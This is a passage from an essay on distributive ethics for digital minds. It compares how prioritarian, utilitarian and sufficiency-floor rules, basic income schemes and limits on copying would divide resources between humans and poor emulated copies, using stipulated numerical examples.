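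For a utilitarian, it makes no difference whether the month's worth of energy gives ten digital minds a year each or gives one of them ten years. For a prioritarian it does. Let one unit of welfare again be a typical human year, with the human at 50 and the digital minds at 5, and let *f* again be the natural logarithm. A month takes the human from 50 to about 50.08. If a single digital mind gets all the energy, it goes from 5 to 15, and the gain in moral value is about 660 times the human's. If ten minds share the energy, each goes from 5 to 6, and the total gain is about 1,095 times the human's. Sharing does more good because a mind's priority weight falls as its life improves. (The next-unit test gives a ratio of 1,200, which is exact only for amounts too small to change anyone's level noticeably.)

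### Where transfers stop

A copy's priority weight falls as it gains, so it can have a strong claim to the next unit of resources without having a claim to everything. The best division comes from moving resources to whoever has the stronger claim until the claims are equal.

Suppose that welfare is proportional to resources. The human holds 50 units of resources and gets 1 unit of welfare from each. The copy holds 0.5 units of resources and gets 10 units of welfare from each, so its welfare is 5. There are 50.5 units of resources altogether, and none are lost in a transfer.

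Utilitarians would approve of transferring the first 4.1 units from the human to the copy, and so would prioritarians, however much extra weight they give the worse off. The transfer raises the copy from 5 to 45.9 and lowers the human from 50 to 45.9, so both the total and the level of the worst off go up. Any further transfer makes the copy better off than the human. The copy still gains ten times as much from each unit as the human loses, but the human now has the greater priority weight.

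Write *e* for the copy's efficiency relative to the human's, which is 10 here. Transfers should stop when the copy's extra efficiency exactly offsets its lower priority weight:

- *e* ÷ (copy's welfare)ᵖ = 1 ÷ (human's welfare)ᵖ

Rearranging this gives the ratio between their welfare levels at the stopping point:

- copy's welfare ÷ human's welfare = *e*^(1/*p*)

The copy needs only 1/*e* as many resources as the human to reach a given level of welfare. Dividing by *e* therefore gives the ratio between their resources:

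- copy's resources ÷ human's resources = *e*^((1 − *p*)/*p*)

When *p* is 2, for example, the exponent is −½, so the copy should have 10^(−½), or about 0.32, times as many resources as the human. Splitting 50.5 units in that proportion leaves 38.4 for the human and 12.1 for the copy. The table gives the results for other weights. The human's final welfare equals the number of units they keep.

| Priority weight | Copy's claim to the first unit against the human's | Units the human keeps | Units the copy ends with | Copy's final welfare |
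|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarianism) | 10 to 1 | 0 | 50.5 | 505 |
| 1/√*w* | 32 to 1 | 4.6 | 45.9 | 459 |
| 1/*w* | 100 to 1 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 252.5 |
| 1/*w*² | 1,000 to 1 | 38.4 | 12.1 | 121 |
| Only the worst off counts | Absolute priority | 45.9 | 4.6 | 45.9 |

Priority goes to whoever is worse off, which is the copy for the first 4.1 units and the human after that. Stronger priority therefore helps the copy more at first but protects the human more later. Someone who wanted to protect humans from a single poor copy would do better to argue for stronger priority than for weaker, even though weaker priority makes the copy's initial claim look less alarming.

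Few people accept the bottom row as a general theory. The usual version is leximin, which ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off individual and breaks ties by the level of the next worst off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Darsh has a serious chronic illness and also gets tension headaches. A pill could either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone in a large group of people who have the same illness but no headaches. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, however large the group is.

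### How efficiency and limits change the division

Making the copy more efficient reduces the human's share only when *p* is less than 1. If each unit of resources gave the copy 100 units of welfare instead of 10, the human's final share of the same 50.5 units would fall from 4.6 to 0.5 with a weight of 1/√*w*. With a weight of 1/*w*², it would rise from 38.4 to 45.9, because the copy would need fewer resources to reach a high level of welfare. With a weight of exactly 1/*w*, the copy's efficiency has no effect, and each gets half the resources.

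That split is equal only because the effects of efficiency and priority cancel out, not because the two parties are being treated equally. The copy ends up ten times better off than the human. Some people do want to spread resources evenly for its own sake. An anonymous referee gave Chappell a case in which a suffering "negative utility monster" is at −220 and nine others are at −200. Each of ten units of resources would relieve 2 points of suffering for the monster or 1 point for anyone else. Giving all ten to the monster would bring everyone to −200. Giving one to each would leave the monster at −218 and the others at −199, and some people may prefer that. Chappell disagrees, arguing that identical treatment is fair only when people's interests are identical. Prioritarians would side with Chappell, since the monster is never better off than the others and gains twice as much from each unit.

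Adler and Treich's work on climate policy contains almost the same calculation as the human and copy case. They consider two generations that share a fixed amount of output. The first can consume each unit itself or invest it, which gives the second 1 + *r* units. The second generation is therefore the more efficient recipient. If welfare is proportional to consumption, the formula above gives the best ratio between the generations' consumption, with 1 + *r* in place of *e*. The stronger the priority to the worse off, the less the first generation should save for a richer successor, and at the extreme both generations consume the same amount.

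Adler and Treich's version also allows for diminishing returns, which the human and copy example ignores. An extra unit usually does less for someone who already has many. They use a second number, here called *a*, for how quickly the benefits of consumption fall off. They warn against confusing *a* with the strength of priority, *p*, because *a* describes how consumption turns into welfare, while *p* is a moral judgement about how much that welfare matters. In the formula for the stopping point, *a* + *p*(1 − *a*) replaces *p*.

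The new expression is a weighted average of 1 and *p*, so diminishing returns move every result towards an equal split of resources. If *a* is ½, welfare rises with the square root of what a being's resources provide. Under utilitarianism, the human then keeps 4.6 of the 50.5 units, compared with nothing when returns don't diminish. Diminishing returns also raise the human's share from 4.6 to 16 units with a weight of 1/√*w*, but lower it from 38.4 to 34.5 with a weight of 1/*w*².

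It is uncertain how quickly returns would diminish for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if a digital mind spent extra money on running faster, its gains would be nearly proportional to its spending at low speeds and would shrink only as the hardware approached its technical limits. But an extra subjective year might add less to a long life than to a short one. Chappell thinks it would be irrational to give up a guaranteed fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or immediate death, possibly because people can fit most of their central projects into a normal lifespan.

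There might also be an upper limit on how well any life can go, which Chappell finds plausible. Suppose the copy's lifetime welfare could not exceed 100. It would need only 10 units to reach that limit and would gain nothing from more. The human would then keep 40.5 units under the first four rules in the table, including utilitarianism, and 45.9 under the last. Such a limit would therefore give a human a good deal of protection against one poor copy.

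### One human and a hundred copies

Now suppose there are 100 copies, each with 0.5 units and a welfare of 5. The next-unit test gives the same result as before. With a weight of 1/*w*, each copy's claim is a hundred times as strong as the human's. But after the first copy receives some help, 99 others are still at 5, so the transfers continue for much longer.

The copies' own holdings bring the total to 100 units. Each copy should still have *e*^((1 − *p*)/*p*) times as many resources as the human, so the human's share is 100 / (1 + 100 × *e*^((1 − *p*)/*p*)) units.

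| Priority weight | Human's final welfare | Each copy's final welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarianism) | 0 | 10 |
| 1/√*w* | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 1/*w* | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 1/*w*² | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| Only the worst off counts | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Stronger priority still protects the human more, but even if only the welfare of the worst off counts, the human loses more than four-fifths of their welfare. An upper limit on welfare doesn't help either, unless it is extremely low, because no copy's welfare ever rises above 10.

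With a weight of 1/*w*, the human loses 49 units of welfare so that each copy can gain 4.9. The human ends up with about a tenth of the welfare of each copy, although the transfers began because the copies were worse off. Prioritarians accept this result because giving one more unit back to the human would cost the copies ten units between them, just enough to outweigh the human's greater priority weight. Critics of the result are objecting to adding up small gains across many individuals, which prioritarians do in the same way as utilitarians.

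The results depend on the ratio of copies to humans, so a world with a billion humans and a hundred billion equally poor copies would give the same figures as the table. Shiller's median estimate for 2050 is 1.34 billion digital minds, or about one for every six people alive today. If all of them were as poor as the copies in the example and every human started with 50 units, a weight of 1/*w* would leave each human with about 43, 1/√*w* would leave 19, and 1/*w*² would leave 48. The drastic results in the table require far more digital minds than Shiller's median estimate.

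### The human's cost of survival

In the model, a human can live on any amount of resources, however small. In reality a human needs a minimum of food and shelter, so the next-unit test can be misleading. Losing one unit does a comfortable person little harm, but it could kill someone who has just enough to survive.

Suppose a human needs 20 units to survive. With one copy, the human would live if the weight was 1/*w* or steeper and die if it was 1/√*w*. With 100 copies, every row of the table leaves the human with too little to survive. The two serious options are then to leave the human 20 units and split 80 among the copies, which gives each copy a welfare of 8, or to give the copies all 100 units, which kills the human and gives each copy a welfare of 10.

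If death leaves the human with a lifetime welfare of zero, the choice depends on the shape of *f*. With a weight of 1/√*w*, taking everything from the human scores higher. With 1/*w* or anything steeper, the score of a life falls without limit as its welfare approaches zero, so no benefit to the copies could make up for the human's death. The human therefore keeps the 20 units, as would also happen if only the worst off counted.

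But lifetime welfare includes past welfare. Suppose the human had already gained 10 units in earlier years, on top of whatever the remaining resources would provide. Death would then leave the human at 10, level with the copies. Taking everything now scores higher with all three weights. It scores higher even if only the worst off counts, because the lowest level is 10 if the human dies and 8 if the human lives. Priority based on lifetime welfare therefore gives less protection to a human who has already lived well than to one who has not.

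This is a ranking of outcomes, and a prioritarian could accept it while denying that anyone may kill a human to bring about the better one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarianism doesn't require the consequentialist view that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Chappell similarly distinguishes giving the suffering monster unowned resources from taking resources from people who would die without them, and calls the utilitarian verdict in favour of taking them defensible but much less obviously correct.

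### Comparing the welfare of different minds

The calculations also assume that we know the human's welfare is 50 and the copy's is 5. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* (2024), Fischer and Sebo argue that comparing the welfare of beings made of different materials, such as humans and AI systems, will be difficult but may be possible. A utilitarian needs to know only how much each being would gain or lose, but a prioritarian also needs to know how well off each one is, on a scale with a meaningful zero.

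Adler and Treich show why the zero point matters. Moving it changes everyone's level by the same amount but not their gains, so utilitarian comparisons stay the same while prioritarian ones change. If the true zero is 4 units lower than we thought, the human is at 54 and the copy at 9, and with a weight of 1/*w* the copy's claim to the next unit is 60 times as strong as the human's. If the zero is 4 units higher, they are at 46 and 1, and the copy's claim is 460 times as strong. A small mistake in placing zero has little effect on the human's weight but a large effect on the copy's, because the copy is so close to zero.

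For any *p* above zero, these weights grow without limit as an individual's welfare approaches zero. Adler and Treich call zero the point of absolute priority. They suggest setting it no higher than the welfare of someone who consumes only enough to stay alive, but accept that people can reasonably disagree. Chappell notes a related worry raised by the philosopher Theron Pummer, who calls it the "Priority Monster". If one individual were far enough below everyone else, the slightest relief for that individual might justify greatly harming all the others.

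The copy might also have no welfare at all. Adler and Norheim explain that prioritarians can deal with uncertainty by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the copy has a 50% chance of having welfare, its claim is half as strong as it would be if its welfare were certain. With a weight of 1/*w*, a copy that certainly has welfare has a claim a hundred times as strong as the human's, so the two claims would be equal if the chance were 1%. For a utilitarian, the copy's claim is only ten times as strong when its welfare is certain, so a utilitarian would favour the human if the chance were below 10%.

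Doubt has more effect on where the transfers stop. With one copy and a weight of 1/*w*, the human keeps 25.3 units if the copy certainly has welfare, 33.7 if there is a 50% chance that it does, and 45.9 if the chance is 10%. With 100 copies that either all have welfare or all lack it, the human keeps 1.0 unit if they certainly have it and 9.1 if the chance is 10%. Moderate doubt about whether digital minds have welfare therefore protects humans quite well when there are few copies, but can fail to do so when there are many.

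### A population that changes

All of these calculations compare outcomes that contain the same individuals. But copies could spend their resources on making more copies, and the formula doesn't determine whether that would be an improvement. Suppose the choice is between 100 copies at a welfare of 10 and 200 copies at 5. If *f* is the natural logarithm, the larger population scores higher, 322 against 230. Subtracting 2 from *f* at every level doesn't change how outcomes with the same individuals rank, because it lowers their scores equally. But it reverses the ranking here, because the smaller population then scores 30 and the larger one −78. Priority weights alone don't determine which version of *f* to use, so a prioritarian also needs a view about when adding a new life makes the world better.

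## How sufficiency floors and basic incomes would treat poor copies

Most of the rules that philosophers and economists have built around a sufficiency floor aim to raise individuals to it, and they can let one individual fall below it if that helps enough others. A floor may therefore not protect humans more firmly than a priority weight would, even though it seems to mark a level below which nobody should fall.

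Suppose we add a floor at a welfare of 20 to the earlier case of one human and 100 copies, again with stipulated numbers. The human holds 50 units of resources and has a welfare of 50. Each copy holds half a unit, has a welfare of 5 and would gain 10 from each further unit. The human can give up 30 units before reaching the floor, and each copy needs 1.5 more units to reach it. The 30 units could bring 20 copies up to 20, or raise all 100 to 8. Bringing every copy up to the floor would take 150 units, three times what the human has.

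### Rules for using a floor

Frankfurt held that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that once they do, it makes no moral difference whether some have more. Knight (2021, *Enough is too much*) calls this the doctrine of sufficiency and takes it to aim at increasing the number of people who have enough. Shields (2012, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*) reports that other philosophers, including Dale Dorsey and Ed Page, have also defended this headcount rule.

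Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the headcount rule from a condition that sounds much more protective. If everyone starts with the same consumption and a change in Alice's consumption makes the outcome worse, then under this condition no change in anyone else's consumption can make the outcome better, so a gain for Bob can't make up for any part of Alice's loss. Chambers and Ye also assume symmetry, which is anonymity applied to bundles of goods, and separability, which means people whose consumption is the same in two outcomes don't affect how those outcomes compare.

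Suppose there were three grades of consumption: low, middle and high. Everyone starts in the middle, and Alice drops to low. By the main condition, moving Bob from middle to high would then add nothing. But the same move would have been an improvement if Alice had stayed in the middle, and by separability Alice's position can't affect whether it is one. The contradiction disappears only if there are at most two grades, enough and not enough. By symmetry, only the number of people who have enough then matters. A condition meant to give absolute priority to the worst off therefore leads to a rule under which Alice's fall below the floor is acceptable if it brings both Bob and Carol up to it.

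A common complaint about the headcount rule is that it favours people just short of the floor. A tiny benefit that lifts one of them over it counts for more than a large benefit to someone who will still be far below. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci 2026) sets out two alternatives that measure how far each individual is from having enough. A total-shortfall rule minimises the sum of these gaps, while a largest-shortfall rule minimises the biggest gap, then the next biggest, and so on. The paper measures the gaps in steps on a scale of capabilities, but both rules work equally well with welfare.

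Crisp and Robert Huseby would give priority to the worse off only among those below the floor. Yitzhak Benbaji defends a similar view, "weak sufficientarianism", in *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006). In his version, the extra weight for being badly off shrinks steadily as someone approaches the floor and reaches zero there. Above the floor, a benefit counts only for its size and the number of people who get it.

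These rules rank people below the floor but leave open how to compare them with people above it. Crisp and Huseby both give absolute precedence to those below, as in the version of sufficientarianism described earlier. Knight argues that this is excessive and that sufficientarians should give great weight to providing enough without letting it override everything else. Shields proposes, more modestly still, that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people and that once they have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change in kind.

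### The human's spare 30 units

All of these rules would transfer the human's 30 spare units to the copies, but would divide them differently. The headcount rule would concentrate them on 20 copies and leave the other 80 at 5. Priority below the floor would spread them so that every copy reached 8. The total-shortfall rule would rank both divisions equally, because each adds 300 units of welfare and reduces the total gap from 1,500 to 1,200.

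This result doesn't depend on absolute precedence, since the copies gain ten times what the human loses. Absolute precedence would matter if the copies were very inefficient, with each unit adding only 0.01 to a copy's welfare. Thirty units would then add 0.3 altogether, and the human would still lose all 30 under absolute precedence. On Knight's more moderate view, the human would keep them if a gain below the floor counted ten times as much as one above it.

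Crisp supports absolute precedence with an example about chocolates. A society can either relieve the severe pain of a small group or give one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people. If each chocolate has any fixed weight, enough rich people would outweigh the pain, which Crisp finds unreasonable. Unlike the badly off in this example, poor copies outnumber the well off, so they have the advantage in numbers as well as need.

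Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that Crisp's judgment about the chocolates has implications few people would accept. Cutting the speed limit by one mile an hour is a trivial inconvenience for people who have enough, and it would spare a few people death or serious injury. If trivial losses above the floor never count against serious losses below it, the limit must be cut. The same argument then applies to the next mile an hour, and to the chocolate industry, because lorries carrying chocolate sometimes hit people. As long as some people are below the floor and more spending would help them, everyone else must give up whatever they have above it, so the floor also becomes the most anyone may keep.

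Widerquist's argument depends on rare diseases and accidents, which can use up any amount of money because the remaining cases get harder and harder to address. Widerquist assumes that giving healthy people enough income is achievable, but copies would put that assumption in doubt. Each copy is cheap to help, but if companies can make copies faster than anyone can raise the money to support them, ordinary poverty could also use up every spare resource. In the example, the human's surplus covers only 20 of the 100 copies.

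Some sufficientarians propose two floors, a low one below which people get strong priority and a high one above which benefits don't count. Widerquist replies that the high floor could become the maximum. Between the two floors, small benefits would again add up, so enough chocolates for people above the low floor could outweigh pain relief for someone below it. A high floor at 40 would help the human slightly in principle, because the loss from 40 to 20 would then count. But the copies would still get all 30 units, because they would gain ten times as much from each one and would also have priority for being below the low floor.

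### Below the floor

Once the human is down to 20, the human and the copies are all below the sufficiency threshold, so absolute priority for those below it no longer determines which of them should get resources.

Keeping the human at the floor takes 20 units, and keeping a copy there takes a tenth as much, 2 units. With 100 units in total, including what the copies already hold, 41 individuals can have enough if the human stays at 20 (the human and 40 copies), and 50 copies can have enough if the human gets nothing. Either way, the headcount rule requires taking the last half-unit from the copies left below the floor, because their welfare makes no difference under the rule if they will miss the floor anyway. Dorsey calls transfers from people further below the floor to people nearer it "upward transfers".

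The total-shortfall rule also leaves the human with nothing, because taking a unit from the human adds 1 to the total gap and giving it to the copies removes 10. If priority applies only below the floor, with a weight of 1/*w*, a copy at 8 has a claim 25 times as strong as the human's at 20, and transfers continue until the human is at about 1. This matches the result under ordinary prioritarianism because nobody ends up above the floor.

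| Rule | Human's final welfare | Copies' final welfare | Individuals with enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0 | 50 copies at 20, 50 at 0 | 50 |
| Smallest total shortfall | 0 | 10 on average, with none above 20 | 0 to 50 |
| Priority below the floor (1/*w*) | 1.0 | 9.9 each | 0 |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 9.1 | 9.1 each | 0 |
| Nobody pushed below the floor | 20 | 8 each | 1 |

The human does much better when there are few copies. With 20 or fewer copies, everyone can have enough, and absolute precedence then keeps the human at 20 or above, even though the copies could get more welfare from the human's last 20 units. With a 21st copy, the total-shortfall rule and priority below the floor both lower the human to 18.5 to bring that copy up to 20.

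The headcount and total-shortfall rules would give the same results as in the table even if the human needed 20 units to survive. A weight of 1/*w* would save the human in that case if death meant a lifetime welfare of zero, as in the earlier survival example, but that result would come from the weight rather than the floor.

### A guarantee for each individual

Only the rule in the last row of the table keeps the human at the floor. It forbids taking so much from any individual that they fall below the floor, however much others would gain.

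Some sufficientarians do write about guarantees. Knight quotes Martha Nussbaum's claim that a just political arrangement must deliver a basic level of capability to citizens, and Elizabeth Anderson's that everyone must have effective access to the social conditions of freedom. But a guarantee that everyone will reach the floor is different from a guarantee that nobody will be pushed below it. Getting all 101 individuals to 20 would take 220 units, and only 100 exist. If the copies are citizens, the arrangement is unjust by Nussbaum's condition, but that condition doesn't settle who should be left below the floor.

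A ban on pushing anyone below the floor protects anyone who is already above it. Here it protects the human, who started with 50 units, and it would protect a rich copy from poor humans in the same way. If all 100 units were unowned, nobody would start above the floor, so the ban would give the human no claim to the first 20. Someone who thinks the human should get them anyway needs a reason other than sufficiency.

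The guarantee also leaves every copy at 8 when each could have been at almost 10. Many people would accept that, but it is harder to accept if the floor is high, because a human could then keep a comfortable life while millions of copies stayed at subsistence. A floor set at survival is easier to defend as an absolute limit, but it protects the human much less.

### Whether humans and copies share a floor

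Setting a floor of 20 for everyone assumes that the same level of welfare is enough for a human and for a copy. Basili and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a sufficientarian rule, under which a set of capabilities that is enough for one individual must be enough for all.

In *What Do 'Humans' Need?* (2023), Davies explains why sufficientarians usually look for universal standards. Two people on either side of a floor may have almost equal lives but very different claims, so the floor needs justification. Sufficientarians often justify it by appealing to goods that every human needs. Davies gives oxygen as an example of a plausibly universal need, but a digital mind would not need it. More ambitious standards, such as being able to plan one's own life, already exclude some humans with severe cognitive disabilities, although Davies argues that many of them live well.

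The ability to plan a life would also be an odd standard for a copy that runs for an afternoon. No amount of help in that time would bring it up to the floor. The headcount rule would therefore give no weight to helping it, while a shortfall rule would still count any improvement. Davies asks why getting closer to such a standard should matter to someone who can never reach it, and suggests that sufficientarians pay more attention to whether individuals are content with their lives or find them tolerable.

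Huseby also bases the floor on contentment. If the copies were content at a welfare of 5, they would have enough on this view, and the human could keep all 50 units despite being ten times better off. This is a real possibility, since Hanson forecasts that lenders would select ems for their willingness to live on little. The standard would also be easy to abuse, because a company could meet its obligations by building workers who were content with almost nothing. Davies recognises that adaptation to bad conditions is a challenge to contentment-based floors even for humans, whose preferences nobody designs in advance.

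Basili and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a group could choose its floor by simple majority without giving any member a reason to vote dishonestly. But in the example the copies would have 100 of the 101 votes, so they could choose the floor by themselves.

### A basic income for humans and copies

A government can't distribute welfare directly. It can only hand out resources such as money, food or computing time, and the same amount of any of these may give a human and a copy very different amounts of welfare. Chambers and Ye's version of the headcount rule compares people's consumption on the assumption that everyone gets the same welfare from the same goods. That assumption fails badly here, because two units of resources raise a copy to the floor but leave a human at a welfare level of 2.

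Shulman and Bostrom apply this problem to universal basic income, a regular tax-funded payment to everyone that is commonly proposed as a response to unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans and can multiply quickly, the money could soon run out. An equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. If the government instead sent payments where they did the most good, digital minds would receive them, because the money that pays for one more day of a human's life could pay for a year of a digital mind's.

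This could happen quickly. In the earlier example of the contract lawyers, a human needed $20,000 a year and an em needed $1,000. Suppose a country has 1,000 humans and a fixed budget of $30 million a year, so each human gets $30,000. When 500 ems join the scheme, the equal payment falls to $20,000, and any more ems push it below what a human needs. With 29,000 ems, it is $1,000, which is just enough for an em but a twentieth of what a human needs. If the government instead spends the money where it brings the most benefit, $1,000 buys either a year for an em or about 18 days for a human, so 30,000 ems could use up the whole budget.

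In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom put equality of resources above equality of welfare. Avoiding discrimination doesn't obviously require giving everyone the same income. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to those who aren't disabled. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, Mathers argues, it is probably permissible to pay them more.

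That seems right as a reply to the equal payment. In the example, the government could pay each human $20,000 and each em $1,000, and everyone would have enough to live on. The budget would then cover the 1,000 humans and 10,000 ems, whereas with the equal payment it could cover only 500 ems besides the humans. Shulman and Bostrom give this reply some support when they compare protecting humans to the common practice of supporting minorities who are expensive to look after, such as elderly and disabled people.

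But Mathers sets aside whether the higher payment would be affordable, and the difficulty returns if it isn't. With 10,001 ems, someone has to go without, and paying according to need no longer determines who. Under the headcount rule it should be a human, since one human's payment would keep 20 ems running. Equality of welfare wouldn't guarantee the human enough either. With one human and 100 copies, it would give the human ten times as many resources as each copy and still leave everyone at a welfare level of 9.1.

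A fixed budget is a harsh assumption, since ems would produce things a government could tax. If each additional em brought in at least $1,000 a year in tax, the scheme that paid by need would never run out of money. The equal payment would eventually need about $20,000 from each to keep humans alive. Mathers also points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for how much cheaper digital minds would be to support. If an em cost nearly as much as a human, the equal payment would not particularly disadvantage humans, though a large enough population of ems could still exhaust the budget.

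The comparison with disability has another limit. A disabled person who needs extra money to live as well as others is usually worse off without it, so need and priority to the worse off support the same payment. But a human may need more money than a copy to survive and yet have a much better life. When Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds as having "greater need", they seem to mean that those minds are worse off and would benefit more, not that they cost more to support. The copy's need is greater in that sense, but the human's is greater if need means the cost of support.

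### Where existing redistribution would send the money

Governments mostly redistribute by income. In *Em Redistribution*, a blog post written shortly before he finished *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that if an em society simply included humans in such a system, money would flow from humans to ems overall. This is because the typical em would be financially poorer than the poorest humans. Hanson doesn't argue that these transfers would be just.

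Income is a poor guide to welfare here. The contented, long-lived mind in the earlier table of lives was far better off than the human, but it could have the same near-subsistence income as the joyless em. A means-tested benefit would treat the two digital minds alike, and taxes on the human could fund both payments. Prioritarians and sufficientarians would have reason to support paying the joyless em, but not the contented mind.

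Hanson expects a few very successful humans to produce large "clans", each consisting of all the copies descended from one person. Most members would earn close to subsistence, though the clan as a whole could be enormous and powerful. Redistribution based only on individual income would therefore transfer money from the descendants of less successful humans to those of more successful ones. Governments could correct for this by considering each clan's size or total wealth, but Hanson sees little precedent for it, because governments almost never tax families for having many descendants to help families with few.

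The transfers might also be small. Hanson notes that nations redistribute little to one another today and expects the same of em city-states, so humans who lived under a separate government might pay nothing. Within a city, Hanson expects less redistribution between clans than there is between families now, because em incomes would be more equal. A costly war could change this. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 15% to 67% in 1917, during the First World War.

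Hanson allows that a redistribution system might adjust for how much less an em needs to live on, as Mathers recommends. But a government that paid humans twenty times as much as ems could save money by turning aid recipients into ems, and Hanson suggests that it might encourage or even require this. At the costs used above, each conversion would save $19,000 a year, enough to run 19 more ems. On Mathers's analogy, this policy would be like paying disability benefits only to people who agreed to an operation that made them cheaper to support. If an emulation is a new individual with the old one's memories, the policy would be even worse, because it would replace the person the government was supposed to help.

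## How further copying changes the claims of poor digital minds

The earlier examples fixed the number of copies, but aid could change that number. Money that lifts poor copies above subsistence also makes it affordable to run more of them. The new copies then compete for the same work and aid, and the first recipients can end up as poor as before.

### How aid turns into more copies

In the contract lawyer example, with the same stipulated numbers, clients' $100 million a year supports about 91,000 copies at $1,100 each. That is $100 more than a copy costs to run, and the least that the willing em will accept for each copy.

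Now a government shares $30 million a year equally among the copies. Each gets $330 at first, which raises its income to $1,430. Since that is above the willing em's minimum, she agrees to more copying, and every new copy takes a share of both the wages and the aid. Copying stops at about 118,000 copies, when each has $846 in wages and $254 in aid. Their total income is then $1,100 each, the same as before the programme began.

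The clients do get 30% more legal work for the same money. The programme would also be hard to end, because wages no longer cover the cost of running a copy. Without the aid, wages could support at most 100,000 copies, so at least 18,000 would have to stop running.

The government could instead promise each copy a fixed sum, however many copies there are. The wage then falls until wage and aid together come to $1,100, and the cost grows much faster than the promise:

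| Aid per copy | Wage per copy | Number of copies | Yearly cost of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,100 | 91,000 | $0 |
| $330 | $770 | 130,000 | $43 million |
| $660 | $440 | 227,000 | $150 million |
| $1,000 | $100 | 1 million | $1 billion |
| $1,100 | None needed | No limit | No limit |

In the first four rows, every copy ends up with $1,100. Once the aid alone reaches that amount, the em will agree to copies that have no work, and copying continues until money or hardware runs out. In practice, hardware and energy would become more expensive as copying continued, so some of the aid would go to their owners.

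Shulman and Bostrom write that population growth through copying would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". A few thousand dollars a year might give any single copy an excellent life, but the claims would never end because meeting them produces more claimants.

Malthus similarly complained that poor relief in England would encourage births without producing more food. Human families have mostly not behaved that way, and birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. Even where human populations grow quickly, each generation takes decades. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that a universal safety net that includes digital minds would need limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

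A prioritarian who considers only who should get the next unit could give away nearly everything. In the earlier case of one human and 100 copies, transfers stopped because the copies' welfare rose and their priority weight fell. If new copies keep pulling the average back to 5, the weight never falls. With a weight of 1/*w*, transfers then continue until the human's welfare is 0.5, a tenth of each copy's. A prioritarian who looked further ahead would see that the aid would leave the existing copies no better off in the long run. The main remaining reason to give it would be that the additional lives made the world better, and priority weights don't settle whether they would.

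### Aid that cannot pay for new copies

The feedback occurs only if someone can spend the aid on running another copy. Suppose the government instead gives each copy free hardware time that it can use only for rest. The willing em might then accept a lower wage for her copies, because their lives would be more pleasant. But wages would still have to cover the $1,000 cost of running each copy, so there could be at most 100,000 copies, and each would keep its rest time.

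Aid in kind, such as free rest, works even better for copies that belong to a company. If the government gave these copies money, the company could charge them more for hardware and use the extra income to make more copies. Free rest would give the company no such income, although it might still encourage some copying if rested copies did better work.

Another option is to help only the copies that exist on a certain date. Later copies would get only their wages, so the aid would not make them more affordable. But a copy made the next day would be just as poor, and on a prioritarian view its claim would be just as strong. If companies expected the government to give in and extend the scheme, they would go on copying. The cut-off would therefore work only if the government could refuse claims that it should accept under its own principles.

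### Bonds and quotas

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two ways to limit copying. Anyone who wanted to create a mind might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or the government might issue a fixed number of permits.

Suppose the bond has to guarantee each new lawyer $2,000 a year for ten years, or $20,000 in all, and the creator gets back whatever the copy's wages make unnecessary. A creator who gained nothing else from the copy would stop making copies once the wage fell to $2,000, which happens at 50,000 copies. The bond would mean fewer copies, but each would have nearly twice the income it would have without the bond. The bond would also have to cover a minimum lifespan, because otherwise an owner could recover the money by deleting the copy early.

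A quota of 50,000 permits would produce the same wage but might leave the copies just as poor. If ems had to rent the permits, they would bid up to $900 a year for each one, because that would still leave a copy with $1,100. The money would go to whoever issued the permits, so the quota would limit the number of poor copies without making any of them richer, unless the government returned the revenue to them.

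Both measures would be difficult to enforce, since copying could happen unseen on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned machines. To protect privacy, they suggest digital inspectors that report any crime they find and then discard their memories of the visit. Even so, such monitoring would greatly extend state power, and it would not prevent copying in countries that refused to take part.

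Another case for limits doesn't depend on the cost of aid. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a newsletter post, points out that digital minds will be cheap to copy but not necessarily to protect. A state that promised to shield every digital mind from abuse could keep that promise only up to some number of minds.

### Whether we would accept the same limits for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing rules like these by asking whether we could endorse them for non-digital beings in a similar position. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. If even a few people did this without being able to support the children, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would then probably restrict reproduction, and conclude that similar restrictions on digital minds may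 be acceptable.

The obvious objection is that people have a right to decide whether to have children. Shulman and Bostrom say that limits on digital reproduction would infringe reproductive liberty if governments applied them to humans. The reactor example is meant to show that this liberty seems nearly absolute only because human reproduction is slow and demanding. They compare such limits to campaign finance laws, which may restrict a billionaire's freedom of speech because a billionaire can do much more with it.

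The example is persuasive about speed, but predicting that societies would impose limits doesn't show that those limits would be just. Governments have imposed cruel limits on human reproduction. Requiring a bond would also make parenthood depend on wealth, which most people would reject for ordinary human families. A poor em who wanted a single copy, much as a human might want a child, could fairly complain that a rule designed for mass production also applied to her.

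If every mind had a small allowance of copies that required no bond, the allowance would have to include a long waiting period, or descendants would have to share it. Otherwise, even a small allowance would be too much at digital speeds. For example, if each mind could make just two copies in its life and made both on its first day, the twentieth generation would contain more than a million minds, less than three weeks after the first copying.

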